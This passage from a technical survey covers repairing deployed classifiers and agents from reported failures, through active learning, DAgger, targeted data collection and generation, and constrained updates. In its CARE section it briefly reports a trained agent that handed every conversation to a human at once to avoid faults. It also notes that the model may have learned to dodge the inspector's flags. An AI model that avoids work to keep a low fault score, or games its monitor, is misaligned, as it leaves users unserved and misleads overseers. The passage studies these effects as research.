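Now suppose the deployed classifier is wrong only on one interval of length 0.002, which could be anywhere on the line. Its error rate is 0.002, and the developer wants to halve it. Labels from outside the interval only confirm predictions that were already correct. Checking points 0.002 apart could take about 500 labels to find the interval, and random labelling needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding it. If the model is equally confident everywhere, its probabilities don't help locate the interval.

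Once the developer has one point inside the interval, they can find each end by binary search. Locating an end to within 0.0005 takes at most 11 labels, so both ends take at most 22. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for this problem, any learner using label queries alone needs on the order of 1/e labels in the worst case. If someone first supplies one example from the interval, the number drops to the order of log(1/e).

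A user who reports a failure supplies this kind of example. Beygelzimer and colleagues formalise it as a search query. The learner keeps the set of classifiers that fit all the labels so far, and a person looks for an example that they all get wrong. They give the case of an editor who monitors a hate-speech filter and spots clear hate speech that got through. A rule that selects examples based on disagreement among the remaining classifiers would never select this one, because they all agree on it.

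Their main algorithm, LARCH, combines the two kinds of query:

1. It begins with the simplest possible classifier, such as one that calls every case a pass, and requests a counterexample.
2. When it receives one, it moves to the simplest family of classifiers that fits all the known examples, such as those with a single failing interval.
3. It draws unlabelled cases and requests labels only for those on which the remaining classifiers disagree.
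4. It then requests another counterexample. If there is none, it tightens the permitted error, and it stops when it reaches the target.

If the failures form k separate intervals, LARCH makes at most k + log₂(1/e) search queries, or about 13 for three intervals and e = 0.001. The number of labels also grows only with powers of log(1/e). Each interval needs its own example, which is a reason to collect varied complaints rather than many similar ones. Another complaint from the edge of a known interval adds very little.

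An expert may need an hour to find one good counterexample, so a variant called AA-LARCH limits how often it asks for a search. If a search takes as much effort as 50 labels, AA-LARCH requests at least 50 labels before each search. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this at most roughly doubles the total effort.

A lack of user complaints doesn't prove that the model has no failures, whereas in the theory, a search query that finds no counterexample proves that none exists. Users may not have noticed a failure, or may have stopped using the product. To treat a lack of complaints as evidence, the developer would have to pay people to look for failures and know how often they find the ones that exist.

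### What the bounds assume

The bounds for LARCH assume that some classifier in the sequence makes no mistakes and that every label is correct. In binary search, an early wrong label sends the search into the wrong half for good. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Asking three annotators about each case and taking the majority answer raises that figure to 93% but takes 30 labels. This works only if the annotators err independently, and in the study by Sap and colleagues many annotators shared the same mistaken view of dialect.

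Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound for noisy labels. If the best available classifier has an error rate of ν, and the developer wants to come within e of it, the bound on the number of labels includes a factor of 1 + ν²/e². For ν = 5%, this factor is 2 when e = 5% and 26 when e = 1%. In such cases the number of labels needed with random labelling grows roughly as ν/e². The advantage of choosing cases therefore shrinks from exponential to a factor of about 1/ν, or 20 here, ignoring constants and logarithms.

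Search queries avoid some of this noise because the person chooses which example to provide. The bounds assume that the best classifier would label that example the same way, which Beygelzimer and colleagues think is reasonable for an unmistakable piece of hate speech. A complaint about a borderline message doesn't meet this assumption, so a developer should check reported failures against the specification before searching for similar examples. *Active Learning of Classifiers with Label and Seed Queries* (2022) notes that seed queries, which also request an example of a given class, can bring exponential savings even when no perfect classifier exists.

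Real messages also don't lie on a line. The general theory instead uses a quantity called the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the input space there is where classifiers that are already close to one another still disagree. It is of order 1/e for an interval in an unknown place, and at most 4 once the learner has one example from inside the interval. The coefficient is very hard to calculate for a large neural network, so a developer can use the theory to understand why a failure report helps, but not to work out how many labels to buy.

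### Active and random labelling in experiments

Tamkin and colleagues compared the least-confidence rule with random selection on four datasets in which some kinds of example were rare. They fine-tuned pretrained models, which had already learned general features from a large dataset.

| Dataset and task | Gain in accuracy over random labelling | How many times fewer labels to match random labelling's final accuracy |
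|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | 11 points | 5 |
| iWildCam: animal species in camera-trap photos | 9 points | 1.8 |
| Treeperson: whether a photo contains a person | 2 points | 1.6 |
| Amazon: star rating of a review | 1 point | 1.3 |

The fivefold saving comes from a dataset that suits the method especially well. Waterbirds consists of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water, so a model can do well using only the background. In the test set, the background matches the bird only half the time. The least-confidence rule selected mismatched images far more often than chance, and accuracy on those images rose by 25 points on average. The savings were much smaller on the three datasets of unedited photographs and real reviews.

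Without pretraining, the same rule gave no benefit or made the model worse, even across a range of training settings. The rule also failed to beat random labelling on the camera-trap photos with one pretrained model, which had learned from a smaller dataset than the others. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretrained models do better because they already represent the relevant features separately. In support, they found that a linear classifier could distinguish the four combinations of bird and background much more easily from a pretrained model's internal features. This fits the blue-square example, since a model can't detect a conflict between two features if it represents only one of them.

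*Plex* (2022), which tested large pretrained models on several measures of reliability, found smaller savings. In its tests, the margin rule matched random selection's best accuracy with 20% to 30% fewer labels.

Vysogorets and Gopal tested eight rules, including random selection, on five standard text datasets. They began with 50 randomly chosen labelled cases and added 50 more in each of 39 rounds. Entropy and least confidence did consistently well and beat the other rules in most settings. Four of the five datasets had only two labels, and there the two rules rank cases identically, so their agreement on those datasets is not independent evidence for each rule. The more elaborate rules were less reliable. BALD and BatchBALD did worse than random selection several times, and core-set did so in nearly every setting where the model's internal features stayed fixed between rounds.

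Retraining a whole language model after every batch also takes a lot of computing time. Vysogorets and Gopal instead computed the model's internal features once, refitted only a simple classifier on top of them in each round, and fine-tuned the full model at the end. On a question-answering dataset, this cut the total time from about 27 hours to about two, and accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 79.05%.

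The examples selected with one language model also worked for fine-tuning another, but this doesn't always happen. In an image experiment, *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) used a pretrained model to select examples for a different model trained from scratch. For most amounts of data, this worked worse than selecting examples without the pretrained model. A developer who plans to replace the deployed model soon should therefore not assume that examples chosen for the old model will suit the new one.

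All of these comparisons use models much smaller than today's leading language models, so their exact savings may not carry over. Most also measure average accuracy on a standard task, where there is no single failure to repair. The results for mismatched birds come closest to a repair and show a larger benefit than the averages do.

Well-chosen labels can still have little effect if the update makes poor use of them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give two reasons. When a developer adds 1,000 new labels to 99,000 old ones and trains on the average loss, the new labels account for only 1% of the examples in that average. A large network can also memorise the new examples and leave its general behaviour almost unchanged. Their method keeps each new batch separate. It takes a trial training step on the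 old data, measures the resulting loss on the new batch, and adjusts the model so that this loss falls as well. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the rare group by up to 29.9%, and on a dataset of online comments by up to 24.0%, compared with other ways of training on actively chosen labels. Because the baselines also used actively chosen labels, these gains don't measure the value of choosing them.

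### Agents that take many steps

An agent's actions affect which inputs it receives next. This is a problem for plain imitation, in which the developer records an expert doing the task and trains the agent to copy each action. The agent learns only from situations the expert reached. After one mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never met, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how badly mistakes can add up. Suppose the agent picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. A first mistake is about equally likely at each step and ruins about half the task on average, so the expected number of mistakes is about T²ε/2. The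 proven bound is T²ε, and on some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T. For a 20-step conversation with ε = 1%, the bound is four extra mistakes.

Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels in the situations that the agent itself reaches:

1. The developer trains a first version of the agent on recordings of the expert.
2. The agent performs the task, and the developer records every situation it gets into.
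3. The expert says what they would have done in each of these situations.
4. The developer adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains the agent and returns to step 2. At the end, the developer keeps the version that did best in validation.

With enough rounds, the extra penalty of the best version is at most uTε plus a term that doesn't grow with T, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the penalty is the number of actions that differ from the expert's, u is at most 1, so uTε is at most 0.2 for the 20-step conversation. This ε is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. It may be higher than the ε for plain imitation, because the agent now has to learn what to do in messy situations too.

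The improvement depends on whether the expert could recover from the agent's mistakes. If a customer-service agent gives wrong information, it can correct itself in the next message, so u is small. If it cancels an order the customer wanted and can't restore it, that one mistake may spoil the rest of the task. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for plain imitation. DAgger also requires the expert to say what they would do in situations they would never have got into, which can be harder than demonstrating the task.

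Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But plain imitation has remained the most widely used approach. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) examines this mismatch between theory and practice, and asks whether the gap between the two bounds is fundamental or could be narrowed by better algorithms or a better analysis.

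### CARE: correcting the first wrong decision

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair process for a deployed customer-service agent at a food-delivery company. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model of 31 billion parameters, and first trained this model to imitate past conversations, most of which GPT-5.4 had handled. After this training, the model resolved 93.0% of simulated cases correctly, up from 79.0%. But the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed fault also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase in faults to errors that appear only when the model acts on its own, the same problem that DAgger addresses.

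Jiang and colleagues then ran five rounds of repair on failures from the model's own live conversations. An outside language model scores conversations for signs of a fault, and the system selects from three groups for close inspection: those with the highest scores, those near the cut-off, and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones. They argue that taking only the highest scores would entrench the scorer's existing biases, while choosing at random would waste expensive inspections. The low-scoring sample can catch faults that the scorer confidently misses. Their experiments don't compare this mix with other ways of choosing.

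After an independent reviewer confirms a fault, the system checks whether the model, a tool or a company policy caused it. If the model caused it, the system finds the first wrong decision and cuts the conversation there. The outside model writes a correction for that decision, using only facts the agent had at the time. In one example, a status tool had reported only that the courier had not picked up the order, but the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction may remove this unsupported claim, but it must not add an order status that the agent learned later. A separate check then accepts or rejects the correction.

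This takes far fewer labels than DAgger, which requires an answer for every situation the agent reaches. Jiang and colleagues discard everything after the first error because a corrected agent wouldn't have reached those later turns. The agent therefore gets no practice at recovering from a mistake it has already made, which they list as future work. They also limit repetition in the repair set, typically keeping at most two examples of the same situation when it involves repeated requests for a handover to a human, and at most five of the same formulaic comforting reply.

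| Version | Simulated cases resolved correctly | Simulated conversations with a confirmed fault | User satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
| Repair round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| Repair round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| Repair round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| Repair round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
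| Repair round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | |

Faults fell mostly in the first and last of the five rounds. The last round used only 280 corrections and cut faulty conversations to 11 out of 559, but the share of cases resolved correctly fell by about one point. Jiang and colleagues chose the final version from four training variants scored on the same test, which could inflate its result. But even the worst of the four had a fault rate of 2.87%, well below the previous version's. The final lead over GPT-5.4 in user satisfaction is not statistically significant, so the live results show parity at best.

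The training method mattered as much as the corrections. In the successful version, the model wrote its own reply at the point of failure. A frozen copy of the model, also given the diagnosis and the correction, then supplied target probabilities for each word of that reply. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained the model to reproduce the 280 corrections directly, it began to issue tool calls without stopping. When they trained it to prefer each correction to the original mistake, it handed conversations to a human in the first turn and resolved only 15.1% of cases. This last version had a fault rate of 1.88%, because an agent that hands over immediately has little opportunity to make a mistake.

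The study can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing failures. It has no control run on the same number of conversations chosen without regard to failure, and the company's engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions. The same inspection procedure found the failures used for training and measured the fault rate, although on separate conversations, so the model may have learned partly to avoid what the inspector flags. Faults that the inspector tends to miss would affect neither the training nor the measured fault rate.

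## Finding or generating training data that resemble the failures

An acquisition rule can select only from cases the developer has already collected. If few of them resemble the failures, the developer has to find, buy or generate new examples. The new examples must be similar enough to the failures to correct them, and most of the labels must be right.

### Searching a large pool for similar examples

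Known failures can serve as search queries. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data-Centric Debugging* with a ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, that they had trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They focused on 160 difficult categories, each with at least three test images that 20 accurate models had all misclassified.

To compare images, they used the second-to-last layer of a network, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar contents usually get similar lists, so the distance between two lists measures how different the images are. The procedure has five steps:

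1. Split the known failures. ImageNet-V2 is a later test set with the same categories. The 1,031 images that the classifier got wrong in one part of it became the seeds for the search, and the 719 it got wrong in the rest became the held-out failure set.
2. Collect a pool. Singla and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each category's names and kept about 953,000 images. Each image took its label from the search term, so many labels were wrong.
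3. Remove near-copies of test images. For each category, they found the smallest distance between any ImageNet training image and any ImageNet test image. They dropped every pool image that was this close to an image in any test set, including the seeds and the held-out failures.
4. Retrieve neighbours. For each seed, they set aside four similar pool images for validation and took 46 more for training, without using any image twice.
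5. Retrain. They added the resulting 47,426 images to the ImageNet training set and trained a new ResNet-50.

The filter in step 3 removed only 929 images. It is lenient because a single near-duplicate pair within ImageNet brings a category's threshold close to zero. Step 4 was limited to pool images with the seed's label. When Singla and colleagues ignored the labels, a search starting from a photograph of a king snake returned similar scenes with no king snake in them.

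They compared the results with those from two other ways of using the pool. The first, a matched control, added the same number of images per category, drawn at random. The second added the whole pool.

| Images added to the training set | Accuracy on held-out failures | ImageNet test accuracy, 160 difficult categories | ImageNet test accuracy, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 62.89% | 76.47% |
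| 47,426 random pool images | 20.17% | 63.91% | 76.37% |
| 47,426 images near the seeds | 29.62% | 64.62% | 76.54% |
| Whole pool (952,022 images) | 23.09% | 49.22% | 75.07% |

Adding the whole pool corrected fewer failures than adding a twentieth of it and lowered accuracy on the difficult categories by almost 14 points. Singla and colleagues attribute this to incorrect labels.

The held-out set contains only images that the original model got wrong, so that model's 0% is not a fair baseline. The same network, retrained on the same data from a different random start, would make somewhat different mistakes and get some of these images right without any repair. The model trained with random pool images corrected 20.17%, so about two thirds of the 29.62% did not depend on choosing similar images. The remaining 9.45 points are a better estimate of the benefit of choosing them.

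Counting new errors as well gives a fuller comparison. The held-out failures came from a set of 1,668 images, of which the original model got 949 right. The accuracies that Singla and colleagues report for the full set imply these counts:

| Images added | Errors corrected (of 719) | New errors (of 949) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pool images | 145 | 113 | +32 |
| Images near the seeds | 213 | 97 | +116 |
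| Whole pool | 166 | 217 | −51 |

In the random control, new mistakes offset most of the corrections, as one would expect if much of the change came from retraining alone. The model retrained with images near the seeds corrected more than twice as many errors as it introduced, but it still failed on about a tenth of the cases the old model had got right.

The advantage was much smaller on a harder set of 264 held-out images that all 20 models had misclassified. Training on the images near the seeds corrected 22 of these, compared with 21 for the whole pool and 8 for the random images. The first method's accuracy was 19.89% on the seeds but 8.33% on the held-out images, so a developer who tested only on the failures that guided the search would have overestimated the repair by more than a factor of two.

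The network used for the search made little difference in the main experiment. DINO, a network that learns from unlabelled images, gave the best result, but the failing classifier's own features came close, at 28.09%. With this method, searching a million images took about five seconds, compared with 19 minutes for an older similarity measure that stored nearly half a million numbers per image.

A similarity search can match on the wrong property, however. In a separate test, the nearest neighbours of a photograph usually showed the same kind of object but much less often the same setting, such as snow or a room. A search for messages similar to the dialect complaints might likewise return many that share their topic but are written in standard English. Reading a sample of the results would show whether the search had found the dialect.

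### How many examples to buy for each group

Some groups cost more to find than others, and some improve more slowly. Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, ask how many new examples a developer should buy for each group with a fixed budget. For each group, they fit a learning curve, which predicts the loss from the number of training examples n:

L = b / nᵃ

The constant b sets the height of the curve, and a larger a means that the loss falls faster. To find a and b, they train the model on random subsets of different sizes and measure the loss of each version on validation examples from the group. They then choose the number of new examples dᵢ for each group i to minimise

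Σ Lᵢ + λ Σ max(0, Lᵢ/A − 1), subject to Σ cᵢdᵢ = B.

Here Lᵢ is the group's predicted loss after the purchase, cᵢ is the cost of one example, B is the budget and A is the groups' current average loss. The second sum is a fairness term that penalises any group whose loss stays above A. The developer sets λ according to how much fairness matters compared with total loss.

Suppose the platform from the earlier example has 400 labelled messages in the dialect and 400 others. Let a be 0.5 for both groups, and b be 12 for the dialect and 6 for the others. The current losses are 12/√400 = 0.60 and 6/√400 = 0.30, so A is 0.45. A new dialect example costs $4, because few annotators know the dialect, and any other example costs $1. The budget is $1,500.

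| Plan | New dialect examples | New other examples | Dialect loss | Other loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for each group | 300 | 300 | 0.454 | 0.227 | 0.680 |
| Lowest total loss (λ = 0) | 226 | 596 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.670 |
| With the fairness term (λ = 1) | 311 | 256 | 0.450 | 0.234 | 0.684 |

With λ = 0, the best plan divides the budget so that the last dollar spent on either group lowers the total loss by the same amount, about 0.0001. Because dialect examples are expensive, this plan buys fewer of them than the equal split does, so a developer who minimises only total loss may move money away from the group that prompted the repair. With λ = 1, each reduction in the dialect loss counts 3.2 times as much until that loss reaches the average of 0.45. The best plan then buys just enough dialect examples to reach that average and spends the rest of the budget on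 other messages.

The example also ignores that buying data for one group often changes the loss for others. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to a dataset of faces, the loss rose for most other groups and fell for white women, whose photographs were the most similar. Their system therefore buys data in rounds, refits the curves after each round, and limits how much the ratio between the largest and smallest groups can change in a round.

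For the faces, Tae and Whang paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk four cents for each photograph they found online. Finding a photograph of a Black man took 68 seconds on average and finding one of an Indian woman took 105, so the system treated photographs of Indian women as about 1.5 times as expensive to collect. The workers sometimes sent duplicates or photographs of people from the wrong group, and someone had to remove these.

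The method did more to even out the groups than to improve the average. In one test on pictures of clothing, with 3,000 new examples, it reduced the loss from 0.472 to 0.341, compared with 0.355 when every group got the same number of new examples. The average difference between a group's loss and the overall loss fell from 0.283 to 0.173, compared with 0.230 for equal numbers. On the faces, the method's advantage over equal numbers was smaller, with a loss of 0.547 compared with 0.554 and an average difference of 0.071 compared with 0.081.

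It also beat buying the same amount of data for every group when each group started with only 30 training examples. The fitted curves were unreliable with so little data, but the method still worked because it needs only a rough idea of which groups will improve most. However, Tae and Whang used 500 validation examples per group to measure the losses, and collecting that many for a rare failure could cost more than the repair set.

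### Spreading a few labels to neighbouring cases

When unlabelled user data are plentiful and labels are expensive, one label can serve several examples. *HybridRepair* (Li, Chen and Xu, 2022) labels a few cases in each failure region and copies each label to neighbouring unlabelled cases. It combines this with semi-supervised learning, in which a model also trains on unlabelled cases, often by treating its own confident predictions as labels. It uses only selected unlabelled cases for this training because semi-supervised methods can go wrong when user data differ from the original training data.

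A copied label is right only if the neighbouring case has the same correct answer. Suppose a developer labels 100 dialect messages and copies each label to five neighbours. This gives 600 training examples from 100 original labels, but if 8% of the neighbours need a different label, 40 of the 500 copies are wrong. The wrong ones will tend to lie near the line between harmless and abusive messages, where a joke and a threat may differ by a single word. Using the model's own confident predictions as labels is also risky in a failure region, because they may be the same mistakes that the repair is meant to correct.

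Li, Chen and Xu report that their method outperformed both earlier repair methods and standard semi-supervised methods, especially when the deployed inputs differed from the training data. Developers are also most likely to need a repair in that situation. Checking a small sample of the copied labels by hand would show whether copying is safe in a particular region.

### Generating images

Some failures involve inputs so rare that even a large pool of data contains few of them. *SafeFix* (2025) deals with image classifiers that fail on groups with too few training examples. For example, a classifier might recognise most cats but miss black cats because its training data included few of them.

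The method starts with real training images and changes the attribute associated with the failures. It uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and ControlNet, an add-on that makes the new image follow the structure of an existing one. A separate model that processes both images and text then checks whether each result shows the intended attribute. The developer adds the images that pass to the original training data and retrains the classifier on the combined set.

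Starting from training images keeps the generated images close to the real data but probably limits their variety, since they inherit the original poses and layouts. The automatic check can detect a cat that came out grey, but not a wrong diagnosis of the failure. If the classifier actually fails on dark photographs, perfect images of black cats in good light may not help. *SafeFix* reports better performance on the failing groups without reducing overall accuracy or introducing new bugs.

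### Generating examples from a map of the subject

For a language model, a generated example usually needs both a question and a correct answer. Knowing why the model failed also helps, because a wrong answer in pharmacology could come from a missing fact or from a mistake in combining known facts. In *Programming with Data*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by building the training data and the test from one structured description of the subject.

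They use language models to extract three kinds of information from textbooks and similar documents: concepts, relations between pairs of concepts, and chains of reasoning that combine several relations. A chain might be that one drug blocks an enzyme, the enzyme breaks down a second drug, and the second drug's level therefore rises. The test questions come from the chains, and the first round of training data comes from the concepts and relations. Wrong answer options are altered versions of the correct chain, for example with one relation reversed.

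When the model fails a question, the system checks the parts of the chain behind it. If the model gets wrong the fact that the enzyme breaks down the second drug, the system treats this as a concept gap and generates examples that contrast the confused facts with the correct ones. If the model gets both facts right but answers that the drug level falls, the system treats this as a reasoning deficit and generates solutions with every step written out. It then retrains the model on this new data mixed with earlier training data on topics the model already handles well.

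Pan and colleagues applied this to 16 academic disciplines, with about 160,000 training examples and 16,000 test questions. They report that each round of repair improved every model they tried, from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. After one round, a 32-billion-parameter model had a higher average score across the 16 disciplines than GPT-5.4 and two other large models. Its scores on two general knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval, did not fall.

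The comparison with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of general ability, because the smaller model had trained on material from the same documents that supplied the test questions. The system prevents training examples from stating the answer to any test question word for word, but it uses failed questions to decide what to generate next. Improvement on those questions is therefore more like accuracy on seed images in Data-Centric Debugging than accuracy on held-out failures. A fairer test would divide the reasoning chains in advance and use only some of them to guide the repair.

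### Searching for failures and training on them

A developer can also generate questions first and keep the ones that the model gets wrong. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions in existing benchmarks and uses a strong language model, usually GPT-5.2, to write new ones. Some of the new questions cover topics unlike those tried so far, which helps find new failure regions. Others make small changes to an earlier question, which shows how far a known region extends.

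The search has to divide a limited number of attempts between questions that have already led to failures and questions it has hardly explored. It gives each question a score:

(share of its variations that the model failed) + β √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of variations tried from this question, N is the number tried from the question one level above it, and β controls how strongly the search favours less-explored questions. Suppose the model has failed six of ten variations of one question and one of two variations of another, with N = 12 and β = 1. The scores are 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 and 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the search explores the second question next, even though its failure rate is lower.

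The question writer can run Python code or search the web to establish the correct answer, and GPT-5.2 then checks the tested model's answer against it. With 100 attempts per benchmark, the 12 tested models failed between 31% and 90% of the generated questions. As with OpenAI's hard test conversations, these rates don't represent ordinary use.

Next, the system groups the failures by both the question and a description of what went wrong. A language model then describes each group after reading some typical failures and some less typical ones. Each less typical failure is paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly, which helps the language model avoid describing the failure too broadly. For the five models where Huang and colleagues report the figure, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group, so a repair based only on the groups would leave many out.

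Human reviewers judged about 94% of the generated questions' reference answers correct and agreed with every automatic verdict they checked. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so wrong reference answers are more common among the failures than among the questions as a whole. If 6.4% of all reference answers are wrong and a model fails 36% of the questions, as DeepSeek-v3.2 did on one benchmark, up to 18% of its recorded failures could be false, and training on them would teach the model wrong answers.

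Huang and colleagues then trained two models on a mixture of failures and, as replay, questions the models had answered correctly. The models wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced the answers that GPT-5.2 judged correct. Accuracy on a set of failure-prone questions improved as the training set grew to between 150 and 200 examples. Beyond that, the gains shrank, and accuracy then dropped slightly. Scores on general benchmark questions stayed stable throughout.

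Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained many redundant failures, which pushed the models towards narrow patterns. If so, 200 has no special meaning, and a more varied set might keep helping beyond that size. The questions cost less than ten cents each on average, so variety is likely to be a tighter limit than cost. The experiment also has the baseline problem of Data-Centric Debugging. Because of how the failure-prone questions were selected, the original models got most of them wrong, so any further training would probably have produced some improvement, and there was no matched control to measure it.

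### Generating examples for failed grading criteria

*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does include such a control. It starts from rubrics, lists of separate requirements for a good answer. For a legal question, one requirement might be that the answer cites the controlling statute. A model can fail that requirement and pass the others, so the rubric shows what went wrong more precisely than a single score for the whole answer.

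Their data came from PRBench, a collection of 1,161 finance and legal questions with 20,443 requirements written by experts. The method has four stages:

1. A language model describes the ability that each requirement tests. It then arranges these descriptions in a tree, from broad abilities such as reasoning about regulations to narrow ones such as applying tax-avoidance rules across borders.
2. The model under repair answers every question, and another model judges whether each answer meets each requirement. Every branch of the tree gets a pass rate.
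3. The system selects the branches with the lowest pass rates, at whatever level of the tree they occur. A branch must contain more than 30 requirements, and the system never selects both a branch and a part of it.
4. A generator writes 40 new questions for each selected branch, and a stronger "teacher" model answers them. About 1,000 of these examples form the training set.

A pass rate based on 30 requirements is still imprecise. If the true rate is 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about eight points, so some branches will look weak by chance. The filters that Gupta and colleagues describe remove repetitive questions but don't check whether the teacher's answers are correct.

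The experiment compared CRAFT with two other methods: EvalTree, which groups whole questions where CRAFT groups requirements, and a random method, which generated examples from the same subject without using the failures. All three used the same teacher, training procedure and number of examples. The table gives average scores on 13 other benchmarks, six in finance and seven in law.

| Model | Finance: random | Finance: EvalTree | Finance: CRAFT | Law: random | Law: EvalTree | Law: CRAFT |
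|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT did better than random generation in all eight comparisons, by about three points on average. Most of that advantage came from two of the models, and in half the comparisons it was 1.4 points or less. EvalTree did better than random generation by about 0.7 points on average. Both methods targeted weaknesses but differed in how much they helped, so how precisely a developer diagnoses the failure may matter more than whether the data target failures.

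The small differences are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues' error ranges cover repeated answers from the same trained model, but not the variation from retraining it. In a separate experiment on how to select branches, the standard version of CRAFT scored 50.4 in law with Qwen3-4B, compared with 53.0 in the main results. This 2.6-point difference is nearly as large as CRAFT's advantage over random data for this model.

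The benchmarks use formats such as multiple choice and short numerical answers, whereas the failures came from long written answers. Better scores therefore suggest that the training improved knowledge or reasoning in the subject, but they don't show how many of the failed requirements the models now meet. Gupta and colleagues also don't report scores from before the fine-tuning, so CRAFT may have improved the models or only harmed them less than the random data did.

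The averages also don't show some large losses relative to random data. In finance, Qwen3-8B scored 82.1 on recognising market sentiment with CRAFT and 71.8 with random data. But on questions about company filings, it scored 12.7 with CRAFT and 21.8 with random data, and on questions that combine tables and text, it scored 36.5 and 48.8. If the platform's users mainly asked about filings, random data would have been better for them.

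## Updating the model without breaking what already worked

Once the repair set is ready, the developer updates the model's parameters. The parameters that contribute to the wrong outputs also help produce correct ones, so an update that fixes the failure can damage other behaviour.

### How a correction spreads

A simple moderation classifier shows how this happens. It adds up the weights of a message's features and removes the message if the total is above 0.5. One word, which is an insult in standard English but friendly in the dialect, has a weight of 1.0. A threatening word has a weight of 0.7, and a spelling typical of the dialect has a weight of 0. A friendly message with the first of these words and the dialect spelling scores 1.0, so the classifier wrongly removes it.

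Training on that message with the label "allow" lowers both of its weights by the same amount. Once each has fallen by 0.26, the message scores 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 and the classifier allows it. But a threat in the dialect now scores 0.7 − 0.26 = 0.44, so the classifier allows that too. The repair set contained no threats, and the weight of the threatening word never changed.

Adding a dialect threat and a standard English insult to the training data, both labelled "remove", can prevent this. With weights of 0.6 for the friendly word, 0.7 for the threatening word and −0.15 for the dialect spelling, the friendly message scores 0.45, the threat 0.55 and the insult 0.6, so the model classifies all three correctly.

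The same thing happens in a large network. If one small training step has size η, the loss on any other example changes by about

−η × (gradient of the repair loss) · (gradient of the other example's loss).

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The correction also helps the other example if the total is positive, and makes it worse if the total is negative.

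### Protecting retained behaviour

Developers usually balance the two aims in one objective, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_repair(θ) + λ L_keep(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L_repair is the loss on the repair set, and L_keep grows as the model loses retained behaviour. The developer trains only on the failures when λ = 0, and the model hardly changes when λ is very large.

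On the platform from the earlier example, cutting the dialect error rate to 10% removed 600 errors per 100,000 messages. If the same update raises the error rate on other messages from 3% to 3.7%, it adds 686 errors. The overall error rate is then 3.83%, worse than the 3.74% before the repair. The developer might still prefer the new model if they consider each error on a dialect message at least 1.15 times as bad as an error on another message, for example because wrongful removals silence one group. But the 0.7-point rise on other messages would exceed the limit of 0.1 percentage points the developer set beforehand.

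With replay, L_keep is the loss on the old examples mixed into the update. A developer without the original data can collect ordinary inputs and use the old model's answers as targets. This also preserves any mistakes in those answers, so the developer should keep inputs from the failure region out of this part of the data.

Another form of L_keep penalises the model for moving away from its old parameters. Tanno and colleagues use a method called elastic weight consolidation, in which the penalty is

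(N/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

N is the number of original training examples, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's predictions on them depend on parameter i. If Fᵢ is 0.5 for one parameter and 0.005 for another, moving the first adds 100 times as much to the penalty as moving the second by the same distance. The developer doesn't have to replay the old examples during the update, but the penalty is an approximation that becomes less reliable as the parameters move further from their original values.

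Developers can also restrict the update itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the old weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-32 adapter forms the addition by multiplying two thin matrices, which together have about 262,000 entries, or 1.6% as many. Training fewer values saves memory, but a small adapter can still change a lot of behaviour.

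With early stopping, the developer ends training before side effects grow too large, as Henn and colleagues did with their 90% limit. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data avoids favouring the latest examples, but the model can still lose old behaviour, as Singla and colleagues' image classifier did.

### A vision-language model trained on its own failures

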